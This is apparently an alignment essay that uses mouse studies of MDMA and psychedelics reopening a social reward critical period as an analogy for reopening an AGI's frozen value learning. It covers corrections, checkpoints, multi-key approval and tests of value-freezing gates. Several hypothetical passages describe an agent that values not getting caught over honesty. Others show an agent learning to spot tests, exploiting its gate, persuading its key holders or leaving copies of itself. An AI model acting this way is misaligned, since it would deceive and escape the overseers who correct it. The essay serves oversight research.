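*Oxytocin-dependent reopening of a social reward learning critical period with MDMA* (Nardou, Lewis and colleagues, 2019) reports experiments on how mice learn from the reward of company. Each mouse spent 24 hours with other mice on one kind of bedding and 24 hours alone on another. The researchers then measured how long the mouse chose to spend on each. Adolescent mice came to prefer the bedding they associated with company. This learning was strongest in males at 42 days old and had disappeared by 98 days, and females followed a similar pattern.

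The older mice had not lost all reward learning, since they learned to prefer a place where they had received cocaine just as well as the younger ones did. Social reward no longer created a new preference in adults, while cocaine still did, which is closer to a selective freeze on value learning than anything in the eye experiments. But the test does not show whether the adults kept the social preferences they had formed when young.

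A single dose of MDMA (ecstasy) restored the social learning in adult mice. The effect began within six hours, lasted at least two weeks and was gone by four weeks. It depended on oxytocin, a hormone involved in social behaviour, acting in the nucleus accumbens, a part of the brain that helps process reward. Blocking the oxytocin receptors there stopped MDMA from working. Using light to stimulate the fibres that release oxytocin reopened the period without any MDMA. The drug also failed to reopen the period if the mouse was alone while the drug was acting.

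Nardou, Sawyer and colleagues (2023), in *Psychedelics reopen the social reward learning critical period*, found that four other drugs had the same effect on adult mice. Those whose effects last longer in people tended to keep the period open longer in mice:

| Drug | How long its effects last in people | Last test in mice that found the period open | First test that found it closed |
|---|---|---|---|
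| Ketamine | 30–120 minutes | 2 days | 1 week |
| Psilocybin | 3–6 hours | 2 weeks | 3 weeks |
| MDMA | 3–6 hours | 2 weeks | 4 weeks |
| LSD | 8–10 hours | 3 weeks | 4 weeks |
| Ibogaine | 36–72 hours | 4 weeks | None |

Giving 50 times as much LSD did not keep the period open any longer. The drugs restored oxytocin's ability to alter connections in the nucleus accumbens. None of them changed the baseline activity of the connections that the researchers recorded or affected how well the mice learned from cocaine.

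Gül Dölen, who led this work, told The Transmitter that the drugs may only prepare the brain for some other experience to change it, which could explain why taking them at a party has different results from taking them with a therapist. BrainFacts' *Psychedelics Can Reopen Periods of Heightened Brain Plasticity* suggests that the setting may even determine which critical period reopens. For example, someone relearning to walk after a stroke might take MDMA together with intensive physical therapy, though this is still speculation.

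In the mice, the period stayed open for days or weeks after the drug had worn off, so any company they kept in that time could have shaped their preferences. Similarly, if operators left an AGI's value learning on after its corrective lessons had ended, ordinary work could undo what they taught.

### Repeating the results, and trying them on people

Psilocybin's lasting effects on mice have been hard to reproduce. In *A multi-institutional investigation of psilocybin's effects on mouse behavior* (Lu, White and colleagues, 2025), five laboratories looked for effects that all of them could find. According to a 2026 review, *Sex-dependent effects of psychedelics*, the mice reliably twitched their heads and showed less learned fear soon after the dose. A day later, the laboratories found little evidence of any reliable effect, including on the mice's preference for company.

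The five laboratories used almost seven times the dose of psilocybin that Nardou and colleagues had used. According to Blossom's summary of the project, *A multi-institutional investigation of psilocybin's effects on mouse behavior*, they also tested social reward learning to see whether psilocybin could reopen the critical period in adults. The finding about preference for company does not answer that question by itself, but it is a reason to be cautious about claims that psilocybin changes social behaviour for weeks.

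Results in female mice may not carry over to males. Shadani, McCoy and colleagues (2026), in *Psilocybin modulates social behaviour in male and female mice*, found that psilocybin made females huddle more at first, and groom more and seek out novelty four hours later. It had no comparable effect on males. The Transmitter reports that housing, lighting and stress may also matter, and that some results suggest stronger effects in animals under long-term stress.

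There is much less evidence from people, and most trials have been small. In one, adult men who took valproate, an epilepsy drug, learned to name musical notes by ear better than men who took a placebo. People normally acquire this skill, known as absolute pitch, only in early childhood. In another trial, fluoxetine added nothing to the benefit of visual training for adults with amblyopia. The rat study's lead author had told Discover, in *Prozac Cures Lazy Eye*, that nobody knew whether the drug would work in the much more complex nervous systems of adult humans.

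In 2013, Nabel and Morishita considered it well established that another drug, d-cycloserine, strengthens fear extinction and prevents the fear from returning in both people and rodents. That would make the drug a useful aid to therapy, but it does not show that the drug reopens a critical period.

*Critical Period Plasticity as a Framework for Psychedelic-Assisted Psychotherapy* proposes that a psychedelic drug puts a patient's brain into an open state, and that therapy then brings up traumatic memories for revision in safe surroundings. The experiment on nets in the amygdala complicates this idea, because removing the nets helped only with new fears, and patients come to therapy with old ones. Psychedelics may work differently. But until researchers measure the open state in people, a patient's recovery cannot show that a critical period has reopened.

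### Reopening a sound value and a faulty one

The eye experiments show that the same treatment can cause harm or repair it, depending on what the animal sees next. The honesty example shows the same for a value. One agent stopped learning with weights of 0.5 on "honest" and 0.5 on "not caught", and the other with weights of 0.1 and 0.9.

Suppose the operators switch learning back on at a rate of 0.1 for both weights. Each agent then alternates between honest acts, which earn 1, and lies that the supervisor misses. In one version, the operators secretly know the right answers and score those lies 0. In the other, they keep the old reward function, which gives the lies 1.

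| Weight on "honest" when learning resumes | After 25 pairs, if missed lies earn 0 | After 25 pairs, if missed lies earn 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.61 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.79 | 0.21 |

When learning is reopened with the better scoring, the faulty agent becomes more honest than the sound one was at the start. The sound agent loses more than half its weight on honesty if learning is reopened with the old scoring. Operators who reopened learning as a precaution, without first correcting the reward, could therefore make a sound agent much less honest.

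The better scoring works only while the agent thinks those lies went uncaught. If it realised that the operators knew the answers, it would count those lies as caught. It already expects 0 for a caught lie, so there would be no error to learn from. It would instead learn to be careful about questions that might be tests, which would change its beliefs about being caught but not its values.

### When a higher learning rate changes nothing

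A programmer can end a freeze on value learning by changing one number, such as the learning rate. Researchers have reopened critical periods in animals by dissolving perineuronal nets, which surround neurons and limit plasticity. An AGI has no such nets, but its value function may still fail to learn after the freeze ends.

Neural networks that learn a long series of tasks can gradually become worse at learning new ones, even if their learning rate stays the same. Researchers call this loss of plasticity. One cause is units that have stopped responding. In a common type of network, a unit outputs zero whenever the weighted sum of its inputs is negative. If the sum is negative in every situation the agent meets, small changes to the unit's incoming weights make no difference to the result, so the training algorithm leaves them as they are:

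change in weight = learning rate × 0

Making the learning rate ten times as high gives the same answer.

Freezing a value function partly protects it from this kind of wear, because its weights stop changing. But the world-model keeps changing the signals that the value function receives. A unit that responded to some of the old signals may respond to none of the new ones, and the operators might not discover this until they try to correct the agent.

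A higher learning rate also makes the units that still work more sensitive to mistakes. If the lever in the earlier example has a value of 0.90 and a fault produces one reward of 0, a learning rate of 0.1 lowers the value to 0.81, while a rate of 0.9 lowers it to 0.09.

Engineers can instead reset part of a network to a random or blank state and retrain it. This removes a mistaken value, along with everything else stored in the same place, but does not guarantee a better result. If the operators set both agents' weights in the honesty example to zero and repeated the original training, one agent would return to 0.5 and 0.5 and the other to 0.1 and 0.9. Early in retraining, neither agent would value honesty much, so the operators would have to keep them from acting.

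Continual backpropagation is a gentler method that resets a few units at a time. It keeps a running score of how much each unit contributes to the network's output, and regularly replaces some of the lowest-scoring units. A new unit starts with random incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero, so at first it does not affect the network's output. The algorithm does not replace it for a while, so that it has time to learn something useful. In experiments with long series of tasks, networks trained this way have kept learning long after ordinary training has begun to fail.

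This method could damage an AGI's values. A unit that matters only in rare emergencies, such as one that makes the AGI refuse to help with a coup, would contribute almost nothing on ordinary days, so the algorithm might replace it early. Designers could exempt such units, but they would have to identify them first.

None of these methods helps much if the fault is in the agent's concepts. Achille and colleagues found that networks trained on blurred pictures for too long never caught up, even after extended training on sharp ones. An AGI with a crude concept of honesty might learn to value it strongly and still not be honest in the sense its operators intended.

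### Restoring a saved copy

Operators of an AGI would have one great advantage over neuroscientists, who cannot return a rat to the state it was in before it received the enzyme. The operators could save a copy of all the AGI's parameters, known as a checkpoint, try a correction on a duplicate, and delete the duplicate if the correction went wrong.

Restoring a complete checkpoint brings back the old values and the world-model they belonged to. The agent loses everything it has learned since, which may be acceptable if the fault is serious. However, the checkpoint has to be older than the fault. If the operators have saved 30 weekly checkpoints, and the fault has been present in every one since it first appeared, they can test a copy from the middle, then repeat this on the half in which the fault began. This finds the last good copy in about five tests. A fault that the tests cannot detect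 could be present in all 30.

A rollback does not undo what the agent has done in the world. If the agent has persuaded people of something or left a copy of itself on another computer, restoring the original version will not change those people's minds or delete the copy.

To keep the agent's newer knowledge, the operators might restore only the value function from a saved copy, but this may not bring back the old values. For example, the saved function might put a weight of 0.9 on a world-model signal that stood for "honest" and 0.1 on one that stood for "polite". If the world-model has since reorganised itself and the two signals have swapped meanings, the restored function will put the 0.9 weight on "polite".

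| Statement | Value with the old world-model | Value with the new world-model |
|---|---|---|
| A rude truth | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| A polite lie | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The agent now prefers polite lies, even though the restored weights are exactly right. A complete swap is unlikely, but smaller changes would distort its values in the same way.

Restoring the saved value function does not correct concept shift. In the earlier example, the agent's concept of honesty stretched while its weight on "honest" stayed at 0.5. The saved weight is also 0.5, so restoring it changes nothing.

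The operators could instead use the checkpoint as a teacher. They would run the complete old agent next to the new one, show both the same sights and sounds, and train the new value function to match the old agent's judgements. This method covers more than the stored examples described earlier, because the old agent could judge scenes that nobody had recorded when the operators saved it. However, it would still judge new technology by old concepts and might misunderstand it. The operators would have to leave out those scenes, even though they might need guidance most there.

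### The order of a correction

These experiments and arguments suggest an order for correcting a brain-like AGI's values, though nobody has been able to try it:

1. Stop the agent from acting, and save a complete copy of it, faults included. The correction may make things worse, and the copy is also evidence of what went wrong.
2. Find out whether the fault lies in the reward function, a concept or the value itself. Switching value learning back on will not repair a concept that has shifted.
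3. Correct the reward function while learning is still off. Otherwise, the agent will start learning from the old one as soon as learning resumes.
4. Prepare the lessons and try them on a duplicate, checking that the value can still change and that it changes in the right direction.
5. Reopen only the values that need correcting, and freeze or anchor the rest. Keep the agent away from ordinary work until the lessons end.
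6. Switch learning off again, then look for the old value in settings that the lessons did not include, because it may return there as the adult rats' fears did.

The honesty example shows a difficulty with step 5. If the operators reopen only the weight on "honest" and keep "not caught" frozen at 0.9, the faulty agent cannot learn properly from the better scoring. An honest act has both features and earns 1, which the two weights already add up to, so the weight on "honest" stays at 0.1. A missed lie lacks the feature "honest", so it cannot change that weight either. The operators therefore have to reopen "not caught" too. The narrowest reopening that works may include values that seem unrelated to the fault.

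### Who may reopen it

Anyone who can reopen an AGI's value learning can also rewrite its values to suit themselves. One person with this power could make the AGI loyal to them, or the AGI could persuade that person to make a change it wanted. The AGI should be able to report a fault in its values, but if it could also reopen value learning, one mistaken value might lead it to rewrite the others.

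Requiring several people to agree makes a bad change less likely, but it also makes a necessary correction easier to block. Suppose three people must all agree, each has a 5% chance of approving a bad change and a 10% chance of refusing a good one, and their mistakes are independent. Compared with leaving the decision to one person, the chance of approving a bad change falls from 5% to about 0.01%, while the chance of blocking a good one rises from 10% to about 27%.

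| Approvals needed | Chance that a bad change goes ahead | Chance that a good change does not |
|---|---|---|
| One of three | 14% | 0.1% |
| Two of three | 0.7% | 2.8% |
| All three | 0.01% | 27% |

Requiring two approvals looks like the best compromise. But an argument that persuades one key holder may also persuade the others, especially if they work for the same company and get their information from the AGI. In the worst case, all three always make the same mistake, and the chance that a bad change goes ahead is 5% whichever rule they use. At least one key holder should therefore come from outside the developer and have independent access to the evidence.

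Pausing the agent should require less approval than changing its values. A needless pause loses some work, but a needless change of values could be hard to notice and might leave the agent unwilling to accept the next correction. One person should be able to pause the agent at once, and the key holders can then take their time deciding whether to reopen its values.

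## Testing a gating scheme before relying on it

Designers would want to use small systems to find the faults in a freeze, an anchor or a gate before anyone depends on a powerful one. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes says his plan is still far from having a test for each of its assumptions. Four tests would cover the main claims a designer might make for such a scheme. Each compares the restricted agent with an ungated twin, which has the same training but keeps its value learning on throughout.

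| Claim to test | Measurement | What the ungated twin does | Result that counts as failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values stay put while knowledge grows | Choices in a fixed set of situations, and knowledge of new facts | Gets the same training | Values change by more than the normal variation between repeated measurements, or the agent learns much less than the twin |
| Choices stay acceptable when the world-model changes | Share of choices that human judges accept | Learns the same facts and keeps learning from reward | Judges accept fewer choices than before, or fewer than the twin's |
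| The gate opens and closes when it should | Shares of updates wrongly allowed and wrongly blocked | Goes through the same events with every update allowed | More errors than a limit set in advance, or errors that favour one kind of reward |
| A planned correction works and leaves other values intact | The faulty value and a list of others, straight after the lessons and again later | Gets the same lessons | The old value survives or returns, or another value changes |

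These tests require a separate value function, which language models lack. Studies of language models therefore cannot show whether a gate would work, but they do show which measurements designers can trust.

### Measuring whether values stay put

The simplest method is to ask an agent the same questions at intervals. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) did this with language models during post-training. They put 550 questions on 11 topics to successive versions of each model and collected five answers to each question. GPT-4o then classified each answer as supportive, opposed or neutral on the topic. When they trained one small model on real conversations with a chatbot, the share of its answers on immigration that were neutral rose by 38 percentage points, coming close to its peak within the first 9% of training.

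Later training on people's preferences between answers usually changed the models' stances much less. The preferred and rejected answers in the usual datasets expressed nearly the same values, so the small change isn't evidence that the stances were stable. When Bhatia and colleagues wrote pairs of answers that took opposite sides, DPO raised one model's support for immigration by 53 points. A test of a freeze is therefore informative only if the ungated twin's values change.

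The same experiment gives some evidence about anchors. With the opposed answers, PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm with a KL penalty, changed the model's support by no more than two points. Bhatia and colleagues attribute this to the penalty, and found that weakening it allowed larger changes. So an anchor can keep a current model's expressed values stable under pressure. But DPO, which also has a reference policy, changed them a lot.

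Training data can influence a model's values in ways that are hard to see. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, trained models to favour the survey answers of one demographic group, then had them answer 5,000 ordinary questions, such as maths problems. Smaller models trained on those answers moved towards the same group's opinions. Designers who teach an agent seemingly neutral facts written by another AI may therefore be teaching it values too.

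Testers also need to know how much the measurement varies when the model hasn't changed. *Beyond Value Benchmarks* (2026) had language models sort 140 items into ranked piles ten times. Two Qwen3 models each produced identical sorts every time, a correlation of 1, but GPT-5.1's sorts had an average correlation of only 0.473. If a model's results vary that much, a modest change in them might be noise.

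### Looking inside the model

Anthropic's persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, measure a character trait from a model's internal activity. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, explain how the method works. To find the direction for "evil", researchers prompt a model to give evil answers and then harmless ones. A second model scores the answers, and the researchers keep only the clear examples. They average the first model's activity at one layer for each kind of answer, and subtract:

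v = average activity for evil answers − average activity for harmless answers

They can then measure how far later training has moved the model in that direction:

drift = (activity now − activity before training) · v ÷ |v|

The dot means multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding up the results, and |v| is the length of v. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) applies this approach to seven traits, taking the directions from the model before fine-tuning and measuring drift along them at every checkpoint. There is some evidence that such measurements track personality changes, since *Where is the Mind?* (2026) reports that persona vectors predict and control the changes that narrow fine-tuning causes.

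The directions can change as a model learns. Moskvoretskii and colleagues traced four traits through 17 checkpoints of a 7-billion-parameter model. Directions extracted after only 0.22% of pretraining still worked on the finished model, but they had a cosine of only about 0.3 with the final ones, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. If a trait's direction turned that far during a test, a change of 1 along the new direction would measure only about 0.3 along the old one. Most of the turning happened early in pretraining, so the problem should be worst for an agent whose designers freeze its values while it is still forming basic concepts.

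Drift may also show only that some training took place. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) compared the internal changes in 24 models, each fine-tuned for a different trait. A single shared direction accounted for about half the size of each change. Even after the researchers removed it, traits with opposite behaviour did not appear as opposite directions. Designers could estimate the shared part by training another copy on neutral material, but they would still need to check behaviour.

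### Changing the world-model on purpose

To test for concept shift, designers can cause it deliberately. They could train a small agent in a simple world where every true statement informs the listener and every false one misleads. They would then freeze the value it places on honesty and teach it, without using reward, that some true statements mislead. Next, they would offer it a small benefit for making a true but misleading statement. Judges should decide which choices are acceptable before they see what the agent does.

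A third agent, frozen but never taught the new facts, would show whether the facts caused any change. The designers should also count how often each agent refuses to choose or seems to choose at random, because Byrnes thinks a frozen agent faced with a confused concept might do either.

Asking the agent about its values would not be enough. In this invented result, its stated attitude stays the same while the meaning of the word changes:

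| Response | Before the new facts | After |
|---|---|---|
| Says that honesty matters | 98% | 98% |
| Calls a plain truth honest | 99% | 99% |
| Calls a misleading truth honest | 10% | 80% |

Sorting examples reveals the change, which the first two questions don't detect. A milder change occurred in the persona experiments, where the same trait names came to cover a different mix of behaviour as pretraining went on. More of the model's "evil" answers involved sadism, and fewer of its sycophantic answers were indirect.

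The choices should also appear in several settings. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five language models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving a life or receiving money. The models chose while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no such task. Their overall rankings were very similar across settings (average correlation 0.96), but on average 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two settings. For the median pair of outcomes, the rate at which a model traded one for the other was 2.47 times as high in one setting as in another.

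Some of the changes directly concerned correcting an AI. For six of seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI from modifying itself above preventing one death there when it was writing a school essay. It did not do so for any region when it was writing a news article or a Reddit post, or when it had no task.

In an experiment on preferences between countries, Trhlik and colleagues found that rewording the question or changing the sampling temperature, which controls randomness, mattered much less than changing the task. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, also found that changing the temperature affected the ranking of models least and changing the decision role affected it most. Designers who only reword their questions could therefore miss most of the variation, as could those who offer only easy choices, such as a cure for a disease against a small debt.

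### Checking the gate

A gate that depends on people being present is the easiest kind to test, because in a simulated world the programmers know who is there. They can compare who was present at each update with the gate's decision. The test events should include difficult cases, such as a recorded voice, a statue, or a person behind a door. If the ungated twin's values hardly change during these events, the gate had little to block.

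A gate that responds to thoughts about reward is harder to check, because nobody has an independent record of what the agent is thinking. The programmers could stage situations that almost force such thoughts, such as showing the agent how to change its score. But a gate that detects the thoughts in these obvious cases might miss them during ordinary work.

The limit on errors should depend on how much harm the errors do. The agent in the earlier example had 36,500 thoughts about reward in a year. To keep the value of tampering below 0.10, the detector could miss at most 10 of them, or one in 3,650.

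A gate with a low error rate can still be biased, for example if nearly all the updates it wrongly blocks are corrections. A second comparison agent, whose gate blocks the same share of updates at random, would show how much of the damage comes from the bias and how much from lost learning.

The test also has to run long enough for the agent to learn to exploit the gate. If the gate wrongly blocks corrections more often over time, the agent may be learning to trigger the thoughts that close it. Measuring only the average error rate over the first day would miss this.

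### Checking a correction

To test a correction, designers could give a small agent a known fault, freeze its values, and follow the steps for reopening them. After the corrective lessons, they would measure the faulty value in situations the lessons did not cover, along with the values they meant to leave alone. They would then return the agent to ordinary work and repeat the measurements.

Liu and colleagues' experiments show how much the training method can matter. They trained 11 versions of a language model to agree with Democrats or Republicans to different degrees, then tried to bring each back to an even balance. A second round of training on example answers restored balance in all 11 when the answers were close to evenly balanced. With DPO, a balanced set left the models close to where they started, and the most one-sided models needed examples that clearly favoured the other party.

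A corrected model may also be less stable than one that never needed correcting. The table compares models that all favoured Democratic answers after three stages of training, showing how often those answers flipped to Republican ones under three kinds of pressure.

| Earlier preference | Told to choose the Republican answer | Last stage of training scaled back | Trained further on Republican answers |
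|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic from the first stage | 11% | 6% | 28% |
| Republican after the first stage | 6% | 57% | 83% |

The middle result is unsurprising, since scaling back the last stage may simply undo the correction. The effect of further training is more worrying, because an agent that resumes value learning after a correction will be trained further. The models that had changed sides resisted a direct instruction slightly better than the others, so a test that used only such instructions would have missed the weakness.

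Liu and colleagues also checked for side effects on eight tests of general ability and three of social bias. They found that scores did not change consistently with the mixture of opinions in training. This is mildly encouraging, but it does not show that correcting one value would leave honesty or corrigibility unchanged.

### How many trials are enough

Suppose an agent passes 300 independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 1%, so at 95% confidence the agent could still fail about once in 100 trials. At that rate, an agent making 100,000 similar decisions a day would fail about 1,000 times a day.

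For large numbers of trials, the highest rate that remains plausible is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials:

| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 11,000 | 0.03% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% |

To show that a detector misses no more than one thought in 3,650, the programmers would need about 11,000 staged thoughts without a miss.

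The trials also have to be independent. Liu and colleagues made 25 reworded versions of each training question, which is a sensible way to get more training data. But if a test used 25 versions of each of 12 questions, and the agent treated every version of a question alike, the 300 trials might amount to only 12 independent ones. Even if the agent passed all 12, a failure rate of 22% would still be plausible.

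Testing one agent 300 times also reveals little about the scheme that produced it. Another agent trained the same way might have learned to avoid being caught instead of to be honest. To test the scheme, designers have to train several agents from different starting points and count each agent as one trial. Even if ten out of ten agents turned out well, a quarter of future agents could still turn out badly.

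### From a weak agent to a strong one

A small agent may pass a test because it cannot do what the designers fear. The agent described earlier, which valued being correctable at 40, would pass every correction test in a simple world where resistance never worked, but a more capable agent with the same values would fail.

Small models can also look more stable than large ones. In Trhlik and colleagues' experiment on outcomes, changing the setting produced significant differences in 12% of comparisons for the smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, and in 33% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Five models from different developers are too few to establish a trend, but the result is a reason not to assume that more capable models are more stable.

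Current models can sometimes recognise that they are being tested, and may then behave differently from how they would in ordinary use.

Minai (2025), in *Bounded Alignment*, argues that no amount of testing could cover every situation a general intelligence might meet, and that its initial values could change as it learned over a very long life. The paper offers no experiments to support these claims. It proposes a lower standard, that an agent's behaviour is almost always acceptable to almost everyone it affects. Testers would still have to put a number on "almost always", and make it much stricter for an agent that could seize power than for one that recommends films.

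Designers could run the four tests on a series of increasingly capable agents and decide in advance which results would make them stop. If gate errors or failed corrections became more common at each step, the designers would have a reason not to build the next agent, even if the current one still passed. Steady rates would be weaker evidence for going ahead, because the ability to defeat the gate might appear suddenly in an agent more capable than any they had tested.
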